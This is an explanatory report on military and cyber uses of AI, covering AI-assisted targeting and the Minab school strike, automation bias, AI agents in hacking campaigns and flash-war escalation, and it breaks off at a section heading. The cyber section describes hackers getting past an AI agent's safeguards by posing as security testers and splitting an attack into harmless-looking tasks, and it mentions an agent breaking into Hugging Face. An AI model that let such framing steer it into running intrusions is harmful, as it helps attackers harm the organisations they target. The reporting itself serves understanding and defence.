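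The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven supported almost all of the American strikes, according to Foreign Policy In Focus's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

On the first morning, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to this attack and another that day in the city of Lamerd. It counted 22 deaths in Lamerd, which leaves 156 at the school, though other counts are higher. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks (Keaten, 2026, *UN-backed experts cite possible US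 war crimes in Iran strikes*). Washington has not directly accepted blame for the school and denies responsibility for Lamerd.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Air Force Times, citing an Amnesty International study of satellite images, reports that the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website. Years before the strike, an American analyst noticed changes at the site. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that others missed the analyst's note and that the military's databases were not connected. The targeting database still listed the site as a military facility.

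This chain of errors began with people and old records. American officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, agreed. Later press reports, which O'Connor summarises, listed over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings among the causes. These explanations are compatible. An analyst may have failed to update the file years ago, and a reviewer in February may have trusted it more because a modern system displayed it.

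The public record does not show whether Maven proposed the school, moved it up the list or only passed the old entry along. It also does not show whether anyone asked for the image-comparison software that could have revealed the new wall, or whether the pace of the first day led reviewers to skip a step. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to CNN, but the Pentagon had not published them by late November.

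### How long a reviewer has

A day has 86,400 seconds. If software proposes 1,000 targets a day and one reviewer is always on duty, each proposal gets 86 seconds.

| Reviewers on duty around the clock | Time for each of 1,000 daily proposals | Staff needed for eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 3 |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 30 |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 300 |

In 86 seconds a person can compare a photograph with a label, but can't read a file of intercepted calls or ask another agency what a building is for. In fourteen minutes they can look briefly at the sources. If three of the ten reviewers have to check each proposal separately, each reviewer has about five minutes per proposal.

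An American army corps that used Maven in exercises aimed for a much faster rate of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, according to Emelia Probasco's 2024 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Probasco found that about 20 people could do work that had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

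The time available for each proposal can differ widely from the average. Proposals arrive unevenly, so if half of the 1,000 came in the first two hours, ten reviewers would have less than two and a half minutes for each. But reviewers can spend longer on some proposals than on others. If 800 were tanks in open desert that took two minutes each, the ten reviewers would have more than an hour for each of the other 200.

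The calculation also ignores checks before and after this review. Analysts may have studied an air base for years before the war, but not a house that software suggested this morning. A pilot may see children in the street and abort, but nobody sees the street when a cruise missile is flying to stored coordinates.

Minab suggests that the information reviewers have matters as well as the time they get. The usual procedure gave them a day or two, rather than 86 seconds, to catch the error. More time with the same outdated file might not have helped, but a recent satellite image or a web search could have.

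Planners also had less need to hurry than they would with an incoming missile. A naval base can't move, and they could have checked it at any time in the years before the war. Striking 1,000 targets in one day may surprise the enemy and overwhelm its defences, but that is a military advantage to weigh against the extra risk of error. By July, Central Command's chief had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

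### Automation bias

Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to confirm that targets are legitimate. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also names automation bias, along with pressure and fatigue, as a likely cause of hurried reviews. This explanation is plausible, but no public experiment has tested it on Israeli targeting officers.

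Some of the best evidence from professionals comes from aviation. In 1998 Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues published a study of 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. The automated equipment failed at several points, and the pilots missed about 55 per cent of these failures even though they were visible on their instruments. The researchers also displayed a false warning of an engine fire. Every pilot who received it eventually shut down the engine, although the other instruments gave no sign of a fire. Most later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

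Skitka, Mosier and a colleague then gave 80 students a simpler flying task. Those without an automated aid noticed 97 per cent of certain events, while those whose aid failed to report the same events noticed 59 per cent. When the aid gave an instruction that their other instruments contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time. The equivalent mistakes for a targeting officer would be missing a school because the software didn't flag it, and approving a strike on a civilian because the software flagged that person as a militant.

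In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested a decision closer to targeting. Volunteers briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, decided which was which, and chose whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. Most changed their minds when it disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50, no better than chance. They had nothing else to consult and did not know the advice was random, so deferring to it was less careless than it sounds. The pilots' mistakes are more worrying, because the correct information was in front of them.

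People can trust machines too little as well as too much. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too readily, and this automation bias levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public, and few published experiments have tested serving targeting officers. The findings give good reason to expect automation bias in a military headquarters, but they are not enough to estimate how large it would be.

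### Two Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), by the former army ranger Paul Scharre, notes that people were "in the loop" both times but did not understand how the system worked.

On 23 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The way it was flying led the Patriot's software to classify it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew believed a missile was coming for them, had about a minute to decide, and fired.

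A British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for this type of missile were far too broad. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the Patriot crew lacked the communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the air traffic. The software had labelled the Tornado a missile. The crew understood the label when they approved the attack, but they didn't know how easily the software could apply it to an ordinary aircraft.

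Ten days later the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers readied in response. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready, and its missiles destroyed an American F/A-18. The officer had not intended to order a launch, but a record of the event would still show a human command just before the missiles fired.

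After the second shootdown, the military effectively took the Patriot out of use for the rest of the invasion, according to CNAS. Soldiers had relied on the system too much, and now they could not count on it even against real missiles. Better training could have helped with both problems by showing crews the conditions in which the software made mistakes.

### Could software make targeting more accurate?

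There is a serious case that human approval could mean much when software proposes the targets. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the mistake at Minab, because it can read far more material than a human staff and a simple internet search would have found the school. Software can also compare this month's satellite image of every target with last year's, which people do badly because it is dull. In the desert example, sorting the easy cases quickly freed more than an hour for each hard one. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) similarly argues that Gospel and Lavender could have been a useful start if enough analysts had investigated each suggestion.

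Since the strike on the school, American officials and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Maven can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. It still can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so a person has to act on its warnings.

There is little evidence that such tools have already reduced harm. The Israeli army told The Washington Post, in a statement carried by the NZ Herald, that its tools had "minimised collateral damage", but it has released no data to verify this. Air Force Times repeats figures first published in 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions. Image recognition has improved since, so these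 figures probably understate the current version's accuracy.

Better accuracy doesn't guarantee fewer deaths if the number of strikes rises. If an army's staff finds 100 targets a week and gets 5 per cent of them wrong, it makes five mistakes. If software raises the number of targets to 1,000 and lowers the error rate to 2 per cent, the army makes 20 mistakes a week, four times as many. A fair comparison therefore needs the total harm as well as the error rate, and an estimate of how many strikes the army would have made without the software.

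Armed forces could collect most of the necessary data by recording how long each reviewer spent on a proposal, which original sources they opened and whether they rejected it. A low rejection rate alone would prove little, since it could result from excellent software or careless reviewers. To tell the two apart, an army could mix known false targets into training exercises, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans. The reviewers' approval would be a real check if they rejected 45 of 50 false targets, but a formality if they rejected only five.

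The same exercises could compare teams with and without the software, given the same targets and time limits. In a war, investigators would also need to examine a random sample of strikes, because looking only at those that cause a scandal would miss most errors. Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a human or a machine decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Lewis added that militaries rarely get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

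## How fast can AI agents attack and defend computer networks?

AI agents can now do in hours much of the hacking work that could take a skilled team weeks, such as studying unfamiliar systems, trying attacks and working out why they failed. This was the slow part of an attack, because a command sent from Europe reaches a computer in America in less than a tenth of a second. In November 2026, Google reported the first attack that ran without a person at any stage. Defenders use AI too, but some of their slowest jobs, such as testing an update before installing it across a hospital, still depend on people.

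### The stages of an intrusion

Most intrusions follow a similar course. Attackers choose a target, map its systems from outside and look for a way in, such as a software flaw or a stolen password. Once inside, they collect more passwords and use them to reach other computers. Then they copy data, damage systems or stay hidden so they can act later.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed public account of AI agents attacking computer networks. In September 2025 the company detected what it believes were Chinese state-sponsored hackers using its programming agent, Claude Code, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers broke into a handful of them.

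| Stage | Who did the work in the 2025 campaign |
|---|---|
| Choosing the target | People |
| Mapping its systems | Claude |
| Finding and testing a weakness | Claude |
| Breaking in | Claude, after a person approved |
| Using stolen passwords to go further | Claude, after a person approved |
| Sorting and removing data | Claude, after a person approved what to take |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at times making several requests per second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. If each intrusion needs ten minutes of review for every two hours of machine work, one operator can run about a dozen at once. People did little of the work but made the most important decisions, as with the Ukrainian interceptor whose attack was "95 per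 cent" automated, so in military terms this was human approval.

The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude's mistakes slowed them down. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results.

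Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. That is quick for an investigation, but slow compared with an agent that can empty a database in an afternoon. This description of the campaign comes only from Anthropic, which could see what its model did but saw less of the victims' networks. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence, so it has a commercial interest in persuading readers that they need it.

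### Attacks in 2026

By September 2026 criminals and lone activists were working in much the same way, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). One criminal group used a single stolen developer credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rewrite it until it went undetected. People still set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole.

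These are the most striking cases, but most attackers use AI for narrower jobs. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. The most common use, on 67.3 per cent of the accounts, was writing malware and other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

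Agents also make it cheap to attack many targets at once. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies. Forlini's *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (2026) reports that the agents tried over 1,200 sites and used about $5,000 worth of AI services, or roughly $50 per successful breach. More than nine in ten attempts failed, but at that price the hacker could afford the failures. Reuters could not determine whether the breaches led to data theft (EconoTimes, *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies*, 2026), so the number of breaches is a poor measure of the harm.

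In September Google had not yet observed an attack that was autonomous from start to finish, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. Two months later it reported one (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The hackers' system watches for updates to widely used software and compares the old and new code to find the flaw the update fixes. It then writes and launches an attack. Data on the hackers' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. People built the system but, like the crew of a Harpy, took no part in the attack once it was running.

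Faster attacks are less stealthy. Otto reports that such tools leave easily noticed traces. Dekel and Fakterman (2026) also found in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* that agents running intrusions used standard tools and left distinct signs of their activity. A company that monitors its network has a fair chance of noticing them, but a small online shop may have nobody watching.

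### Measuring the agents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking tasks and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It then calculates the length of task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The tasks would become almost three times as long in a year at the first rate and almost six times as long at the second. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so the test could no longer measure them well.

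AISI also built two simulated networks, one for a company and one for an industrial plant. The attack on the company network takes 32 steps, and a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. It also completed the attack on the plant network, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. Two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly complete the attack on the company network, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

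These results show that models can plan and carry out a long attack, but overstate how well they would do in a well-defended network. The simulated networks are small, the model starts with access, and nobody is trying to stop it. Setting off an alarm has no consequences, so the model isn't penalised for activity that would expose it in a real network.

Laboratories can ban hackers from their own services, but not from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found in July 2026 that the leading open models hack about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, defenders have about half a year after a new ability appears at a leading laboratory before hackers can use it without supervision.

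### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Malware could act without an operator long before AI agents existed. Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, so the malware had to work without instructions. It changed the centrifuges' speed while showing the staff normal readings, and may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

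The security company Symantec counted around 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, many of them outside Iran. Stuxnet did no physical damage on almost all of these because its destructive code ran only when it found a particular arrangement of Siemens controllers and motor drives. Its makers could limit its effects this well because they knew in detail what equipment the plant used. Stuxnet also had limits on its spread, but they worked poorly. An infected USB stick could pass it to no more than three computers, and it was programmed to stop spreading in June 2012.

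NotPetya had no comparable test of whether it had reached the right victim. In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian tax program. It used stolen passwords and a flaw in Windows to copy itself from computer to computer, and made the contents of each one unrecoverable. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg, it took down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. It spread abroad through the internal networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. It crippled the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and even hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. Maersk needed about ten days to rebuild its systems.

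Microsoft had fixed the Windows flaw three months earlier. Installing the update would have slowed NotPetya but not always stopped it, because the stolen passwords also worked on updated computers.

An AI agent could in principle be more careful than either. It could read the files on a computer, work out who owns it and leave if it has reached a hospital by mistake. But Stuxnet's makers could test its fixed rule in advance, whereas an agent that invents passwords might also misidentify the network it has entered.

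### What defenders automate

Security software already blocks suspicious emails, scans for known flaws, disconnects infected computers and cancels stolen passwords, often without human approval. AI models can also search a company's own systems for weaknesses. AISI reports that it tried several models on its research platform and that all of them found problems worth fixing. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) reports that the company analysed the intrusion largely with AI. According to Forlini, the closed model it tried first refused to help, so it had to switch to an open one.

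People still take much longer to notice an intrusion than an agent takes to carry one out. The security company Mandiant found that in the cases it investigated in 2024, intruders typically went unnoticed for 11 days. CrowdStrike, a competitor, found that criminals that year took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first computer to another. The fastest took 51 seconds, which only an automatic response could have stopped in time.

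Updating software is slower still. Mandiant calculated that the average time between the release of a fix for a flaw and the first known attack on that flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five in 2023. Verizon's 2025 survey of breaches found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in firewalls and similar equipment, and fully fixed only about half of them. The two studies cover different flaws, but together they suggest that many systems stay open to attack for weeks.

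AI is likely to widen this gap, though less than the number of attacks suggests. On 21 October 2026, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but Otto reports that most did not work. Faster updates can't stop attacks on "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Google counted attackers using 22 of these in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025.

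Organisations have good reasons to be slow to install updates, which can break programs that a factory or hospital depends on. In July 2024 CrowdStrike automatically sent out a faulty update to its security software, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Sending each update to a small group of computers first would limit such failures but leave the rest exposed to attacks for longer.

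### Blocking and striking back

Automatic blocking mostly affects the defender's own network. If the software wrongly locks out an employee, a colleague can restore their access in minutes. Disconnecting a power station would do more harm, so operators of such systems often keep a person in charge of that decision.

An automatic counterattack may hit the wrong computer, because hackers usually route attacks through machines they have taken over. In 2014 Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, told *Wired* that the agency was developing MonsterMind, a program that could block attacks and strike back automatically. Snowden worried that someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and that the program might then hit a Russian hospital.

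The hospital could not easily undo the damage, and its government might see this as an unprovoked attack. If that government also had an automatic system, the two systems could attack each other repeatedly before anyone had checked the original mistake. Blocking the hospital's traffic would have stopped the original attack with far less risk.

### Does speed favour the attacker?

For now, attackers have the advantage, at least against organisations that are slow to update their software. An attacker can use a method that fails 11 times out of 12, but a defender whose updates failed that often would break its own computers. Making attacks more expensive may not help much. If better security had stopped 90 of the 100 breaches in the Reuters case, the hacker would still have paid only about $500 for each of the other ten.

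Defenders have advantages that may matter more in the long run. They know how their networks fit together and can use AI to look for flaws before releasing a program. One fix can protect millions of users if they install it. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the company found a criminal group in 2026 preparing a large-scale attack with a zero-day exploit. Google believes AI helped develop the exploit and says it may have prevented the attack.

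Large software companies can use these advantages better than a school or a small shop can. Many older flaws will also remain in equipment that no one updates. AI could therefore make well-run networks safer while leaving others in greater danger.

### Finding out who did it

A government that wants to punish an attacker must first identify them. Investigators compare the malware with earlier cases, trace the servers and payments, and sometimes use spies or intercepted messages. In 2014, the United States blamed North Korea for the attack on Sony Pictures within 25 days. Britain and the United States took nearly eight months to blame Russia for the NotPetya attack.

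Governments often know more about a cyberattack than they announce. In February 2018 hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware that contained false clues pointing to North Korea. About two weeks later American officials told *The Washington Post* that Russia was responsible, but prosecutors did not charge Russian officers until October 2020. Such delays occur partly because governments have to gather evidence they can make public without exposing their sources.

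AI weakens some of the usual clues about who carried out an attack. A complex operation used to suggest a state or a large criminal group, but Anthropic warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of either. Hackers who run agents through stolen AI accounts also make their activity look like the account owner's. In the autonomous attack that Google reported, the evidence for Russian-speaking hackers was Russian comments in the code, which an impostor could have written. Google did not name a group or a state.

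AI companies can sometimes help identify attackers, because they have records of what hackers asked their models to do. Anthropic publicly blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for the 2025 campaign about two months after detecting it. Hackers who run open models on their own computers leave no such records with a company.

International law allows countermeasures only against the state responsible, so a government that retaliates within minutes risks breaking the law and starting a dispute with a country that did nothing. If it waits eight months, the attack is over and retaliation looks more like punishment than defence. The government can block the attack and help the victims on the first day, because neither requires knowing who was behind it.

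## Could weapons reacting to each other escalate a war before people can stop it?

They could in theory, if both sides' weapons react automatically, operate close together and answer each attack with a larger one. No known war has started or escalated this way. The concern rests on reasoning, a comparison with stock markets and a few wargames. Although these weapons kill people, the reasoning is much the same as for two cyber defences that keep striking back at each other.

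### The flash war argument

Paul Scharre popularised the idea that weapons reacting to each other could escalate a war before people can stop it, in *Army of None* and in Foreign Policy (2018). The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer had already set out the steps in more detail in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), which argues for a ban. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.

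Reacting first is an advantage, and a drone that waits for its operator reacts seconds later than one that doesn't. In 2016 Bob Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, said the United States would hand decisions to machines only in contests faster than human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare. He added that it might have to reconsider if it faced a rival more willing to delegate such decisions.

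Each side also hides its software, because an enemy who knew what made a drone fire could avoid setting it off, or set it off on purpose. This secrecy makes it hard to issue a believable warning. Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist, compared a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window for the other to see. Showing an enemy the software wouldn't be as convincing, because the government could change the settings minutes after an inspection. Captured drones reveal some information about the software, as the unencrypted computer from the attack on Zaporizhzhia did, but only about the version that crashed.

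Nobody can test the two sides' systems together before they meet. Suppose one country's drones fire at anything that comes within 500 metres, and the other country's drones move closer to inspect any aircraft that turns towards them. Each rule may have worked well in trials against an imagined enemy. But when the two patrols meet, one of the first country's drones makes a routine turn towards the other patrol, which moves within 500 metres to inspect it, and the first country's drones open fire.

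Escalation also needs a trigger, which could be a false alarm. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms facing each other during a political crisis. The software has a fraction of a second to evade or fire, because the side that waits may lose its swarm. It could misclassify glinting sunlight as a rocket flame, or a malfunction as an attack. People caught similar false alarms in the Cold War because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours.

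*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which governments program "red lines" into fleets of tens of millions of drones. Each automatic response crosses the other side's next line, until the war has killed almost everyone. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a simpler scenario, in which an accident or false alarm triggers policies of automatic retaliation. No country has yet automated its armed forces to anywhere near this extent.

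Some steps in the argument that weapons could escalate a war this way are much more certain than others. Armies certainly keep their software secret and can't test it against the enemy's. Weapons that react automatically also exist, but they are mostly defences such as the Phalanx, which shoots at the incoming missile and not at the ship that launched it. The least certain step is the assumption that each reaction would be larger than the one before.

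In "When Speed Kills" (2019), the political scientist Michael Horowitz examines speed and loss of control as distinct characteristics of autonomous weapons (GovAI, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*). A flash war needs both, whereas the slow-circling Harpy involves loss of control without much speed.

### The 2010 stock market crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of them within the next 20 minutes. Two regulators took nearly five months to publish a full explanation, which appears in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

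The May 6 flash crash began with an investor who wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor used a program that sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and passed them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up owning only about 200 more. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

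At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover, even though the program kept selling until 2.51. The pause interrupted the feedback loop even though it was far too short for anyone to work out what had happened.

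The halt covered only E-Minis, and many individual shares kept falling. A few sold for a cent. In response, regulators required every American exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). They later revised the market-wide halts too, and since 2013 a 7 per cent fall in the main index has stopped all share trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed each time.

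### Why war has no trading halt

A trading halt works because every order passes through an exchange's computers. The exchange can see both sides, its rules bind everyone, and it stops all the traders at the same moment, so none of them loses out to the others by stopping. Exchanges can also undo some of the damage, as they did after the 2010 crash by cancelling more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

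No international body has the power to make two armies pause, and deaths can't be undone. Scharre said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that there is no good way to call a "timeout" in war.

A government can still build pauses into its own weapons. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania suggests adapting the stock market's trading halts for military AI. For example, a drone swarm could stop firing after 20 shots until a person authorised more. A pause by one side is enough to break the feedback loop, because the loop needs both sides to keep reacting. But a pause can't stop attacks already on their way, and the enemy may use it to destroy the drones that have stopped, a risk traders don't face when a market halts.

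Defense One (2015) recommends keeping a person involved as a "human circuit breaker". This only works if the person is watching and understands what they see. In 2010 the investor's staff had about 13 minutes to switch off the selling program before the exchange stepped in, and they left it running for another six minutes afterwards.

### How fast an exchange of fire could grow

Feedback can also escalate slowly. In April 2011 an out-of-print biology textbook reached a price of $23.7 million on Amazon, a case that Altmann and Sauer also cite. Two sellers' programs had each been setting a price based on the other's. Michael Eisen, a biologist who tracked the prices, worked out that one program charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, while the rival charged 1.2706 times the first one's. Together, these multipliers raised the price by about 27 per cent each round. With about one round a day,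 the price doubled every three days, and nobody intervened for weeks.

An exchange of fire has a similar multiplier. Suppose two drone swarms answer each other's attacks, each attack is 5 per cent stronger than the last, and people need ten minutes to understand the situation and stop it. If the swarms react every two seconds, they get through 300 rounds in that time, and the last attack is about 2.3 million times as strong as the first (1.05 to the power of 300).

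| Time between reactions | Rounds in ten minutes | Size of last attack if each reaction is 5% stronger | Size of last attack if each reaction is 5% weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 300 | 2.3 million times the first | Almost nothing |
| 20 seconds | 30 | 4.3 times | 0.21 times |
| 1 minute | 10 | 1.6 times | 0.60 times |
| 10 minutes | 1 | 1.05 times | 0.95 times |

No army could fire that much. If the first attack used one drone and each side had 1,000, they would run out of drones after about 95 rounds, or just over three minutes, long before people ended the exchange.

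If each reaction is 5 per cent weaker than the one before, the exchange dies out. With a reaction every two seconds, the attacks halve in size every 27 seconds and add up to only 20 times the first. In this case faster reactions help, because they end the fight sooner.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each reaction is only 1 per cent stronger, the attacks grow twentyfold over 300 rounds instead of two-millionfold. If people need one minute to intervene instead of ten, the two-second swarms have time for only 30 rounds, and the attacks grow by a factor of 4.3. Shortening the time people need to intervene therefore limits escalation as much as slowing the weapons by the same factor.

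The calculation holds the multiplier constant, but a real one would change from round to round. It would tend to fall as each attack destroyed drones that could have fired back, and rise if commanders sent reinforcements. Nobody has published a measured multiplier for any real pair of weapons. The calculation also ignores missed shots and drained batteries. It measures only the amount of force, but the most dangerous step may be a change in the kind of target, such as when a drone that has been fighting other drones hits a ship with 200 people aboard.

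How much weapons escalate a war by reacting to each other depends heavily on what people program them to do. Shooting down a missile gives the enemy's weapons little to react to. Altmann and Sauer point out that some defences can already fire automatically at the source of an attack, which gives the enemy's weapons more to react to. An exchange between two very fast systems that only block attacks should die down, while two slower systems that hit back harder could keep escalating.

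### Weapon speed and decision speed

The missiles in the bottom row of the table take long enough to arrive that people have a chance to think, however fast the software is, and the same is true of much of war. A quadcopter flying at 110 kilometres per hour needs five and a half minutes to cover 10 kilometres, but less than seven seconds to cover 200 metres. Software that decides in a tenth of a second instead of ten seconds hardly changes the longer attack, but it could determine the outcome of the shorter one.

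Commanders under long-range attack often gain nothing by firing back before the missiles land. They can use the time to check whether other sensors show the same attack. But if the missiles are heading for their own launchers, commanders who wait may lose any weapons they haven't fired.

A flash war is most plausible with attacks that reach their targets almost immediately, such as cyberattacks, jamming, lasers, and guns or drones at close range. It is much less plausible between missile forces on different continents.

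Better sensors can also give people more time. A ship's own radar gives about 90 seconds' warning of a low-flying subsonic missile. A drone carrying a powerful enough radar at an altitude of 1,000 metres could detect the same missile from about 140 kilometres away, nearly eight minutes before impact. Horowitz (2026) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that if software recognises a launch sooner, leaders have more of the flight time left to think.

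A navy could use the extra six minutes to check the target, or it could fire earlier. The same drone could also find the enemy's launchers, and an enemy that fears losing them has a reason to shoot first. Horowitz expects this pressure to be worst when sensors threaten the submarines and mobile missiles that a country relies on to retaliate after a nuclear attack, though destroying them all would be very hard.

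### Leaders still have to choose

Once the two swarms have used up their drones, somebody has to decide whether to send more. Horowitz argues that many predictions of disaster underestimate how much leaders dislike limiting their own options. Leaders want to control how a conflict escalates, and armed forces want weapons that work as intended, so both have reason not to let software start a war.

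Leaders have shown restraint in similar cases. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth more than $100 million. President Trump approved strikes in response, then called them off, saying it would be disproportionate to kill 150 people over an unmanned aircraft. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. It killed nobody, and Pakistan protested but didn't fire back, though a system programmed to return missile fire automatically might have.

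Restraint was easier because no one had died. Leaders can misjudge a confusing clash even when they have hours to think about it. On 4 August 1964 two American destroyers off North Vietnam reported a torpedo attack that historians now believe never happened. The reports relied mostly on radar and sonar, and within hours the commander at the scene warned that freak weather and an over-eager sonar operator might explain many of them. President Johnson ordered air strikes that same day. Three days later Congress authorised the use of force, and the United States fought in Vietnam until 1973.

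A short clash between machines could have the same effect. Ruhl (2022), in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* and an online discussion of it, accepts that physical limits slow many weapons but argues that a flash war could still set off a slower one. In Ruhl's example, a fight between automated cyber systems accidentally spreads into the computers that control nuclear weapons, and the other side mistakes this for preparation for a first strike. Each decision after that might take hours, but the people making it would be mistaken about what was happening.

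Investigators might need weeks to correct that picture. The regulators who studied the 2010 crash needed months, even though they had every trade on record. After a three-minute battle at sea, each government would have records from its own drones, if any survived, and little reason to trust the other's. Each government would also have to explain its losses to an angry public.

Fear of a fast war might do harm even if no such war happened. Horowitz describes leaders who worry that they could lose a conventional war before they had time to think. They might respond by giving local commanders permission to use nuclear weapons, or by planning to launch them as soon as they receive a warning of attack. But Horowitz notes that nuclear-armed states already plan for conventional defeat, so the prospect of a quicker defeat would not necessarily change their behaviour. The danger is greater if conventional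 and nuclear forces share a command network, because an attack on the network used by conventional forces would also be an attack on nuclear command.

The objections make a war fought by machines from beginning to end seem less plausible, but they are weaker against the possibility that machines could start a fight that people then choose to continue.

### Wargames and experiments

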